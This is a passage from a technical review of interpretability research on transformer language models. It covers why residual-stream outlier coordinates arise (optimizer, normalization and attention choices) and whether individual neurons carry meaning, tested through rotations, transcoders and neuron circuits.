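Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

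A model trained without LayerNorm's mean subtraction and with a single gain for all coordinates still had the outliers, though LayerNorm was the first suspected cause. The tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, slightly heavier.

Another suspect was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very large number to a very small one loses digits of the small one, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model had barely changed its loss, which counts against this explanation. Precision could still have mattered for the gradients during training, however, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

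- In the "shared rotation" model, every layer reads from the stream through the same rotation and writes to it through the inverse. The layers have a common set of axes, which differs from the stream's.
- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers have the same axes.

Both models trained as well as the original, and the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in both. Measuring the shared-rotation model's activations in the axes common to its layers revealed tails as heavy as the original's. With independent rotations, only small tails appeared, mostly in early layers.

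The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, which are also the axes along which Adam keeps its running averages. When each layer has different axes, an axis for one layer is a random direction for the others, so the layers can't jointly build up a large value on it. Both models performed well, which also suggests that training doesn't need the layers to share axes. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the likely cause because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left, but they had not trained a model without it.

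### Training without Adam

Training a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories with Adam raised its excess kurtosis above 100. The excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent and momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

The slower training is a possible confound. The two models had the same loss, so the one without outliers wasn't undertrained, but gradient descent might have avoided outliers because it changed the weights more gradually. He and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce outliers even with AdamW. They also found that gradient descent again produced weaker outliers than Adam in an image classifier without attention, where the two optimizers converge at similar speeds.

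*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that keeps Adam's speed. It runs Adam in randomly rotated axes, as Maes and colleagues did, with a separate fixed rotation for each weight matrix. Adam's running averages for different matrices therefore no longer line up with the residual stream's coordinates or with each other.

They also tested a rival cause. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend somewhere. The first token often receives this spare attention, since it is the only token that every later token can see. In GPT2-Medium, it receives 52% of all attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The largest stream values also tend to occur there, which led some to think that sinks cause the outliers. To remove the sinks, Kaul and colleagues used

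softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …),

which lets all of a head's attention weights be close to zero.

The next table comes from their experiments on 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models without biases. It uses the version of kurtosis with a baseline of 3. They trained the gradient descent models for eight times as many steps as the others.

| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
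|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | Softmax | 263.7 | 26.9 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 244.7 | 26.5 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
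| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |

With a single gain and softmax-1, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 140.0 to 3.0 and left perplexity almost unchanged. The number of training steps was the same, so slow training can't explain the difference. But part of the effect could come from something other than the change of axes, because Maes and colleagues found that random rotations also make Adam's step sizes more alike.

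The last three rows complicate the claim that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam with a gain per coordinate had a kurtosis of 380.9, higher than Adam's with the same normalization. The gains are a plausible explanation because they give each coordinate its own effective learning rate under any optimizer.

The value of 323.0 with ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the stream rotates. If OrthoAdam's rotations are uniformly random and all coordinates share one gain, neither the optimizer nor the normalization favors the stream's axes, so some other part of the setup must have aligned the outliers with them. Kaul and colleagues don't identify which part.

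### The first token and the other tokens

Kaul and colleagues also trained models for longer and measured kurtosis separately for the first token and the remaining tokens. The models in this table have 130 million parameters, a single gain in each normalization step and no biases.

| Changes | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
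| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2 model, softmax-1 mainly reduced the outliers on the first token, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced those on the other tokens. This fits Kaul and colleagues' conclusion that attention sinks and outliers have separate causes. The Llama 2 results fit it less well, because OrthoAdam had almost no effect without softmax-1. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on the others, without increasing perplexity.

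*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) also found that the outlier peaks in the residual stream depend on both the optimizer and the attention function. Switching from Adam to gradient descent removed the peaks but left the attention sinks in place. Replacing softmax with ReLU in the attention layers removed the peaks even when the model was trained with Adam, so Adam doesn't always produce them.

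### Adam with and without normalization

The clearest evidence that Adam isn't sufficient to cause outliers comes from He and colleagues. They first trained 130-million-parameter transformers using AdamW and several kinds of normalization. LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without a trainable gain all led to large outliers, and the last had the highest kurtosis. Moving the normalization after the residual addition didn't prevent outliers either.

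The "Outlier Protected" block removes the normalization steps that precede each attention and MLP layer. Simply deleting them makes training unstable, so the block multiplies each layer's output by a small factor, which shrinks as the network gets deeper, before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalizes queries and keys, and it can rescale the input to the MLP's activation function.

Models with the Outlier Protected block trained about as well as standard ones and had much weaker outliers, even though AdamW's updates depended on the coordinate axes in the same way for both. At 1.2 billion parameters, both designs reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis, averaged over layers, exceeded 600 after 6 billion tokens, while the Outlier Protected model's never reached 10.

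A smaller experiment, on models with 125 million parameters, varied the architecture and the optimizer together. One of the three architectures has gates on its attention outputs, which allow a head to contribute nothing. A larger constant ε in Adam's denominator makes step sizes more equal. SOAP runs Adam along axes that rotate with the layer. These figures use He and colleagues' kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1.

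| Design | AdamW | AdamW with larger ε | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, LayerNorm before each layer | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP reduced the standard model's kurtosis by more than 90% and improved its perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Like OrthoAdam's success, this is evidence against the idea that outliers disappear only when training is slow. SOAP still uses separate step sizes for different directions, so its low kurtosis suggests that outliers depend on fixed axes as well as unequal step sizes. The gated model still had a kurtosis of 16.7 under SOAP, perhaps because its LayerNorm gains remained tied to the coordinates.

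*μnit Scaling* (2025) reports another way to avoid outliers, which is to change how weights and activations are scaled. Its models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, lacked the outliers that standard models of the same sizes had in their layer inputs. The paper doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Removing every dependence on the axes

If outliers arise only when some part of training depends on the axes, removing every such part should eliminate the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, though their aim was to make models easier to compress. They made three changes to a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters.

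One study replaced Adam with Muon, a rotation-equivariant optimizer, for the weight matrices inside the network and gave each normalization step a single gain for all coordinates. It kept Adam for the embeddings, because using Muon there would have slowed training by a further 6%, but added a trainable matrix after the embeddings and another before the output. Both matrices start out orthogonal, so the axes along which Adam updates the embeddings no longer coincide with the axes of the residual stream. After training, one can multiply the extra matrices into the neighboring weights.

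The table shows excess kurtosis, with a baseline of 0, after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Optimizer inside the network | Optimizer for embeddings | Single gain | Extra embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
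| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam inside the network had little effect on the outliers as long as Adam still updated the embeddings and each coordinate had its own gain. Using Muon for the embeddings as well left a kurtosis of 361.35, probably because of the gains. Only the model with all three changes had no outliers, and a longer run on one trillion tokens gave the same result. Training with these changes took about 2% longer than training with Adam.

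The second row is the most relevant to other models trained with Muon, because people usually train the embeddings of these models with Adam. One can't assume that such a model has no outliers without checking its normalization and measuring its activations.

These results fit the earlier symmetry argument better than the simple claim that Adam causes outliers. Anything in training that breaks rotation symmetry, whether Adam's running averages or the gains, makes outliers possible. Their size depends on the rest of the architecture, and standard normalization and softmax attention both seem to contribute to them. In ordinary models, Adam is still the most important source of broken symmetry, since outliers persist under Adam without gains and disappear in many models when only the optimizer changes.

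### The missing mechanism

These experiments don't show step by step how Adam makes one coordinate grow. It isn't obvious that it should, because Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, which spreads the change over all coordinates. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models are the ones connected to outlier coordinates. A few weights must therefore have received unusually large updates in total, but Kaul and colleagues don't explain why those weights did.

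He and colleagues offer part of an explanation. Suppose the rows of a matrix X are the stream vectors of n tokens with d coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If K is their version of kurtosis, then

n²d·K + C = S,

where C is the sum of squared dot products between different columns of X, and S is the sum of squared dot products between all pairs of rows, including each row with itself. C measures how strongly coordinates vary together, and S measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. The identity holds because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same sum of squared entries.

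If all tokens have orthogonal vectors of equal length, S is nd². If they all have the same vector, S is n²d², so K or C has to be large. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues found that the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000, and the average similarity between its tokens peaked above 0.8 at about the same point in training.

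But similar tokens don't have to produce outliers. Suppose every token has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). Then K is 1 and C is 12n². If every vector is instead (2, 0, 0, 0), K is 4 and C is 0. S is 16n² in both cases, and a rotation turns one vector into the other. Similarity between tokens allows a large K, but an axis-dependent part of training has to determine how S is divided between K and C.

He et al. also split each change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate. The higher-order terms contributed most to the increase. This is consistent with the finding that lower learning rates reduce outliers, but it doesn't predict which coordinate will grow.

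### How a trained model produces massive activations

More is known about how trained models produce their largest values. "Massive activations" are extreme values that occur in a few coordinates and on only a few tokens, often the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models.

In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 MLP layers writes the massive values into the stream. They stay there through most of the network because later layers only add to the stream, and their additions to these coordinates are usually a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The 31st MLP layer then writes values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them.

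The responsible MLP layers use SwiGLU. For the affected tokens, the gate values are in the range where SiLU changes its input very little, so the layer behaves almost like a bilinear one. Some of its neurons have gate and up rows that point along nearly the same line, and large down weights to the outlier coordinates. Each of these neurons therefore roughly squares one component of its input. For outlier coordinate k, the layer's output is approximately

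λₖ(s·x)²,

where x is the normalized input, s is a direction of length 1, and λₖ is a very large number. Doubling the component of x along s makes the output four times as large.

The direction s is nearly the same for all outlier coordinates in the layer, so they become large together and in nearly fixed ratios. This happens on very few tokens because the input has to line up with s. Several outlier coordinates can therefore carry a single signal, and a researcher who wants to know what triggers them would do better to study s, or the neurons that read it, than each coordinate separately.

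Normalization then turns the large values into something close to a constant. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 999 have size 1. Dividing by the root mean square, 31.6, reduces the large coordinate to 31.6 and the others to 0.03. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the other coordinates contain. Sun and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters, which attention heads can use to create sinks. When they changed the normalization, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

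### Whether outlier coordinates encode anything

A model can depend on an outlier coordinate that carries little information about the text. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, training 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in how they move information between tokens. The models with softmax attention developed one dominant stream coordinate, whose size was roughly constant across tokens and layers.

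They removed this coordinate from the inputs to the queries, keys and values, or replaced it with its average over tokens. The table shows the resulting increase in perplexity. The recurrent model replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size memory that gradually fades.

| Model | Coordinate removed | Coordinate replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 2,765.2% | 7.9% |
| Softmax attention with normalized queries and keys | 389.3% | 2.7% |
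| Recurrent model with fading memory | 9.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the coordinate severely degraded the softmax models, but replacing it with a constant did little harm. The attention layers therefore mostly use its average value, which works like a bias. In the first model, removing it for the queries and keys raised perplexity by 1,691.3%, compared with 7.6% for the values, so it mainly affects where heads attend. Replacing it with a constant still raised perplexity by 7.9%, so its variation has some use.

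According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), outliers also let a model rescale its other features. Because normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, a larger outlier makes all other features smaller. Removing the outliers harmed the models, but adding gates that could directly rescale features reduced the outliers and maintained or improved performance. This would explain why deleting outliers harms a finished model, while models trained without them, such as the one from Park and colleagues, perform well. Those models can learn another way to rescale features during training.

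*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that models need outliers even when a single residual stream doesn't have to serve as both a scratchpad and the basis for predictions. Vemula split the stream into a scratchpad and a protected part used for predictions, and an outlier still appeared in the protected part of a model with 290 million parameters. Its average size was 7.0 times that of a median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected part concentrated it further.

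However, the outlier was on coordinate 22 in both parts of the stream. The map that copies information from the scratchpad to the protected part starts as the identity matrix, so it may have copied the outlier along with the rest of the content. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the protected part needs its own outlier.

Much of this disagreement is about why models need a large, nearly constant vector, not why that vector lies on a coordinate axis. Dividing by the root mean square shrinks other features by the same amount whichever way the large vector points, and attention heads can read a constant from any direction. Park and colleagues' model, for example, still had attention sinks, but the heads responsible for them spread large query and key values over many coordinates, whereas the Adam-trained model concentrated them in a few.

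Outlier coordinates may carry information besides the constant. Vemula cites earlier work linking them to token frequency in the training data. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) proposes using massive activations as interpretable control knobs, which would work best if their values corresponded to something a person could name.

### Reading single coordinates

Outliers are evidence that training treats some stream coordinates differently from random directions, but they are weak evidence that the other coordinates are worth interpreting individually. In the invented stream with 1,000 coordinates, a single outlier raises kurtosis to 825 even though the other 999 have no preferred axes. Deleting it brings kurtosis back to 3. To test whether the ordinary coordinates are also special, a researcher would have to remove the outliers and then compare the remaining coordinates with a random rotation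 of them.

A sensible first test of an outlier coordinate is to replace it with its average, as Nazari and colleagues did. If the model's predictions barely change, the coordinate mostly acts as a constant, and looking at the texts where it is largest will probably reveal more about token position than about meaning. If the predictions change a lot, the coordinate's variation is worth studying.

Outliers can also distort the results of studies that don't examine individual coordinates. Suppose two tokens' vectors share a value of 100 in one coordinate and are unrelated in the other 999, which have variance 1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.91, so the vectors appear almost identical. Subtracting the average vector over many tokens removes the shared value, and the similarity drops to about zero.

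## Whether the neurons singled out by activation functions carry meaning

An activation function singles out the neuron axes in a network's computation, but those axes need not represent anything a person could name. One possible test of whether a direction in a layer is meaningful is whether a short description predicts when it is active. If breaking rotation symmetry matters for meaning, neurons should pass such a test more often than randomly rotated directions in the same layer. This advantage should vanish in a layer with no activation function, provided nothing else in training favors the layer's axes.

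Both comparisons are necessary. A high pass rate for neurons is weak evidence that they carry meaning if random directions pass just as often. If neurons pass more often, the cause could be the optimizer or a normalization gain, unless the advantage disappears when the activation function is removed.

### Rotating vision networks

Early evidence went against the prediction. As Godfrey and colleagues recount, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that many projections of a hidden layer, not only its neurons, look semantically coherent.

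The images that give a direction its largest values can be misleading, though. Suppose one neuron has the value 10 on images of dogs and 0 on all others, another has the value 10 on images of wheels and 0 on all others, and no image contains both. The mixture 0.6 × dog neuron + 0.8 × wheel neuron is then 8 on wheels and 6 on dogs. If the images are ranked by this value, the top ones all show wheels and the dogs appear only further down, so the mixture looks like a wheel detector.

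Bau and colleagues (2017) instead used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is active with the parts that people have labeled with a concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the two match well enough. The researchers applied a random rotation Q to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, along with partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of interpretable units fell as α increased.

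Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, which adds each block's output to a running sum, much like a transformer's residual stream, but then applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without those ReLUs. The third was a version of ConvNeXt, a newer design that also applies no activation function to the sum.

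| Network | Activation function on the layer | Interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | ReLU | Fall |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fall |
| ResNet-50 without ReLU on the sum | None | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rise |

This is the most direct test of the prediction, and both parts of the prediction held. The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it differs so little from the original. ResNets normally use BatchNorm, which treats each channel separately during training, but that evidently wasn't enough to make the channels more interpretable than random mixtures of them.

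It is less clear why rotation would help in ConvNeXt. The reason may be that a few directions vary far more than the rest. If a single channel with very large values tracks the sky, a rotation adds some of that channel to every unit, and many units might then look like sky detectors. This would increase the number of interpretable units without adding any distinct concepts.

The test also misses any concept that is not on its list. Networks without ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in every basis, so ReLU may make a layer easier to interpret in general, as well as favoring its axes.

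### Matching neurons between networks

If the task determined what individual neurons mean, networks trained separately on it should have matching neurons. In the stitching experiment described earlier, the match was only partial, since a general linear map joined two networks better than reordering and rescaling their channels did.

Godfrey and colleagues also compared activations directly. They scaled each channel's list of values to length 1, found the best one-to-one matching between two networks' channels, and computed

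similarity = 1 − δ/(2√d),

where δ is the remaining distance between the two sets of matched channels and d is the number of channels. In a five-layer image classifier, the similarity was 0.62 at an early layer and 0.44 at a later one. When they allowed any rotation instead of only a matching, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

These similarities are easier to judge as cosines. Two lists of length 1 with cosine c are a squared distance of 2 − 2c apart, so they correspond to average cosines of about 0.71 and 0.38 between matched channels. Even the lower figure may overstate the match. ReLU outputs are never negative, so unrelated channels can have a positive cosine unless one first subtracts each channel's average.

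In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took each neuron in one GPT-2 Medium model, which uses GELU, and found the most correlated neuron in each of four other models trained from different seeds. With thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be high by chance, so they repeated the search against a random rotation of each layer and subtracted the resulting correlation. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%).

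Those neurons are good evidence that training returns to some of the same axes. But the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and a neuron can recur in every model without having a simple description. A neuron could also have a clear meaning in one model while another model spreads the same concept over several neurons.

### More features than neurons

Superposition explains how a neuron can lie on a privileged axis and still have no single meaning. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons but needs to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is Python code and whether it is a recipe. It could use these values:

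| Text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Python | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one neuron's value, n₁, is 1 for French and recipes and 0 for Python, and another's, n₂, is 1 for Python and recipes and 0 for French. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the next layer can recover French as ReLU(n₁ − n₂), Python as ReLU(n₂ − n₁) and recipes as ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1). Each expression is 1 for its own kind of text and 0 for the other two.

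The arrangement fails on a Python program with French comments, which gives (1, 1), the same values as a recipe. If French and Python each occur in 1% of texts and are independent, this error occurs once in 10,000 texts, a small drawback for an extra feature. If each occurred in half of all texts, the error would occur in a quarter of them. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare.

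A privileged basis also makes it useful to keep features apart. When a feature has its own neuron, the activation function acts on that feature alone, so a negative bias can remove weak interference without affecting anything else. A layer without an activation function lacks this benefit. Whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on whether this benefit outweighs the value of representing more features.

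The number of neurons affects that balance. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied it in networks small enough to understand fully. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, describes later work in which adding neurons to each layer of a toy model reduced polysemanticity but required more computation. The survey also reports disagreement about whether single-meaning neurons help a model. One group found that having fewer of them improved performance, while another found that they became more common as models became more capable.

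### An activation function designed for interpretability

Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to shift the balance by changing the activation function. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each value by its share of a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z).

In a layer with four neurons, a feature of length 4 that lies on one neuron gives z = (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU returns about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which has 95% of the original length. If the feature is spread evenly over all four neurons, z is (2, 2, 2, 2) and SoLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has 25% of the original length. ReLU leaves both vectors unchanged. SoLU thus penalizes spreading a feature over several neurons, whereas ReLU only makes the axes different from other directions.

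According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, which published the work, SoLU increased the fraction of neurons that appear to correspond to understandable concepts. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) also reports that training with different activation functions improved its scores for neuron explanations.

These results support the view that the activation function affects whether individual neurons carry meaning, but SoLU doesn't rule out superposition. The spread-out feature keeps a quarter of its length, and later weights could amplify it again. The extremely sparse weights discussed earlier are another way to concentrate meaning in individual units, but they require much more computation.

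### Scoring neurons against other directions

OpenAI's study also gave researchers an automatic way to test whether a neuron carries meaning. One language model writes a short explanation of the neuron based on texts that activate it. Another uses the explanation to predict the neuron's value on each token, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in the GPT-2 model that OpenAI studied. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that neurons in the tenth layer had an average score of 0.147, compared with 0.718 for directions that the researchers had optimized to be easy to explain. Optimizing for the score itself favors those directions, but the layer clearly contains directions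 that are much easier to describe than a typical neuron.

Neither number measures how interpretable random directions are. The 2023 post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* tested them in Pythia-70M, a small language model with GELU activations. In one MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, features from a sparse autoencoder scored higher for interpretability than neurons and random directions. The post concludes that the model's features are only weakly anchored to the neurons. The first 30 or so principal components were also highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons.

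The post also tested whether random directions score badly only because their values are noisier. Adding a negative bias and a ReLU to remove weak activations made no noticeable difference to the random directions' scores. This counts against the idea that any direction would look meaningful after the same thresholding.

Residual stream coordinates unexpectedly scored well above random directions, even though no activation function acts there. The scoring method explains part of this, because it combined text fragments with high activations and randomly chosen fragments. If a coordinate is near 10 throughout passages full of numbers and near 0 elsewhere, the explanation "numeric text" gives a correlation close to 1 without explaining any variation within a passage. When the post scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the autoencoder's features did best on both.

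But the scoring method doesn't explain why coordinates had this advantage over random directions. Adam and per-coordinate gains, both common in such models, can each make training treat the stream's coordinates as special. Testing the prediction that the advantage vanishes without an activation function therefore requires a model whose optimizer and normalization are also rotation-equivariant.

### Neurons in current language models

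By 2025, many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong units for studying language models and had switched to learned features. Three later studies challenge that conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of neurons that account for a prediction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are wide networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of neurons that work together across many texts.

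| Study | Models and activation functions | Measure | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (SwiGLU), Gemma 2 2B and 9B (GeGLU) | Units needed to reproduce a choice of verb form | About 200 neurons nearly suffice in Llama | MLP outputs, sparse-autoencoder features |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | 13 transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models (GeGLU or SwiGLU) | Share of feature activity that comes from features matching a neuron | About half or more in late layers | Other transcoder features, transcoders from other seeds |
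| Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (SwiGLU) | Share of new texts where a small group accounts for at least one layer's effect | 10.3% | A random baseline, 3% |

None of the three studies includes a random rotation of the neurons among its main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show how much each result depends on the neuron axes. That dependence differs between the studies.

### Small circuits

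Arora and colleagues gave Llama incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top k, and replaced all the others with their average values. If m is the resulting preference, they define

faithfulness = (m − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ is the intact model's preference and m₀ is the preference with every neuron replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference. They also checked that removing the circuit destroyed the preference.

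Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP layers' output coordinates, which have no activation function applied to them. They attribute this difference to the activation function, which makes the neuron basis privileged. An improved method for estimating influence then closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features.

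That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the axes. Each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, and the most influential output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers. Rotating the neurons within each layer would isolate the effect of the axes.

A rotation doesn't necessarily make circuits larger, as the temperature and humidity network shows. On the input (1, 2), the two original neurons each contribute 2 to the output of 4. After the 53-degree rotation, they contribute −0.4 and 4.4. Keeping only the second neuron and setting the other to zero gives half the output in the original network and 110% of it in the rotated one. A small circuit can therefore appear in an arbitrary basis, because the search picks coordinates whose contributions happen to be large, and it may have thousands to choose from.

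A second experiment provides better evidence that these neurons carry meaning. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons. They selected 23 whose existing, automatically written descriptions looked relevant, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way the labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

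Changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. A random direction could change an answer too, but it would be surprising if the change matched a description that someone else's method had produced earlier. These results call for some caution because the 23 neurons were selected from 257, and the rest may have had less useful descriptions.

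### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

A transcoder learns only from an MLP layer's inputs and outputs, so its training objective doesn't involve the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski still found many features whose reading and writing directions both had a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron, far more than chance would produce.

A gated neuron has two reading directions, its gate row and its up row, which complicates the comparison. When the gate value is large, the neuron's value is close to the product of its gate and up values. As in the bilinear layers, this product is a difference of two squares, so the neuron's value is most positive when the input lines up with the sum of the two rows and most negative when it lines up with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. This also avoids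 relying on the sign of a neuron's value, which is a convention.

In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like features' share of feature activity rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. They were rare in early layers. To test which features were reproducible, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features each from different seeds. They found that 9,800 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million features each, only 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were neuron-like.

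This is strong evidence that the neuron axes are special to the layer's function, even without a rotated control, because a transcoder would be unlikely to keep recovering the same neurons if a rotated set described the layer equally well. It is weaker evidence that the neurons carry meaning. The function a gated layer computes usually determines its neurons' rows, so a transcoder that imitates the layer well can recover a neuron whether or not a person could describe it.

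Shabalin and Piotrowski tested meaning separately, using an automated measure of how easily the texts that activate a unit can be recognized. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the texts with the highest activations, but noticeably worse when the test sampled texts from the whole range of activations. The mixture of dogs and wheels had the same pattern, with one theme among the strongest activations and others among the weaker ones. A description of a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be accurate and still miss much of what the neuron does.

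Individual neurons also fail to represent some concepts that transcoder features represent. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase was most active on that phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, though it reached 20.1% in a Gemma 4 model with many expert MLPs and therefore many more neurons. In another case, three polysemantic neurons responded to the Russian word for "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to red.

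It is uncertain how many of these extra features the model uses. A simplified model with only the most active neurons and a small trained correction matched the original model's text predictions more closely than a transcoder did, although it reproduced the MLP layers' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders add may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

### Groups of neurons

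A concept can also correspond to a group of neurons rather than a single neuron. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million texts, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They then tested each group on new texts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and removing almost all other neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction.

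One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model favor words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the next token do not change. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, plus four neurons that are active on most texts, and removed the other 86,006 in those layers, the divergence was 0.053.

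Yet no single neuron in the group was necessary. In tests that kept only the group and the four common neurons, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, because the others compensated. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them was related to "an". Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

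Groups of up to 128 neurons passed both tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The random baseline was 3%, so the first figure is partly due to chance. Most groups did fairly simple things. A language model labeled 42.3% of them as completing common phrases, 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens, and only 3.7% as retrieving facts or computing something.

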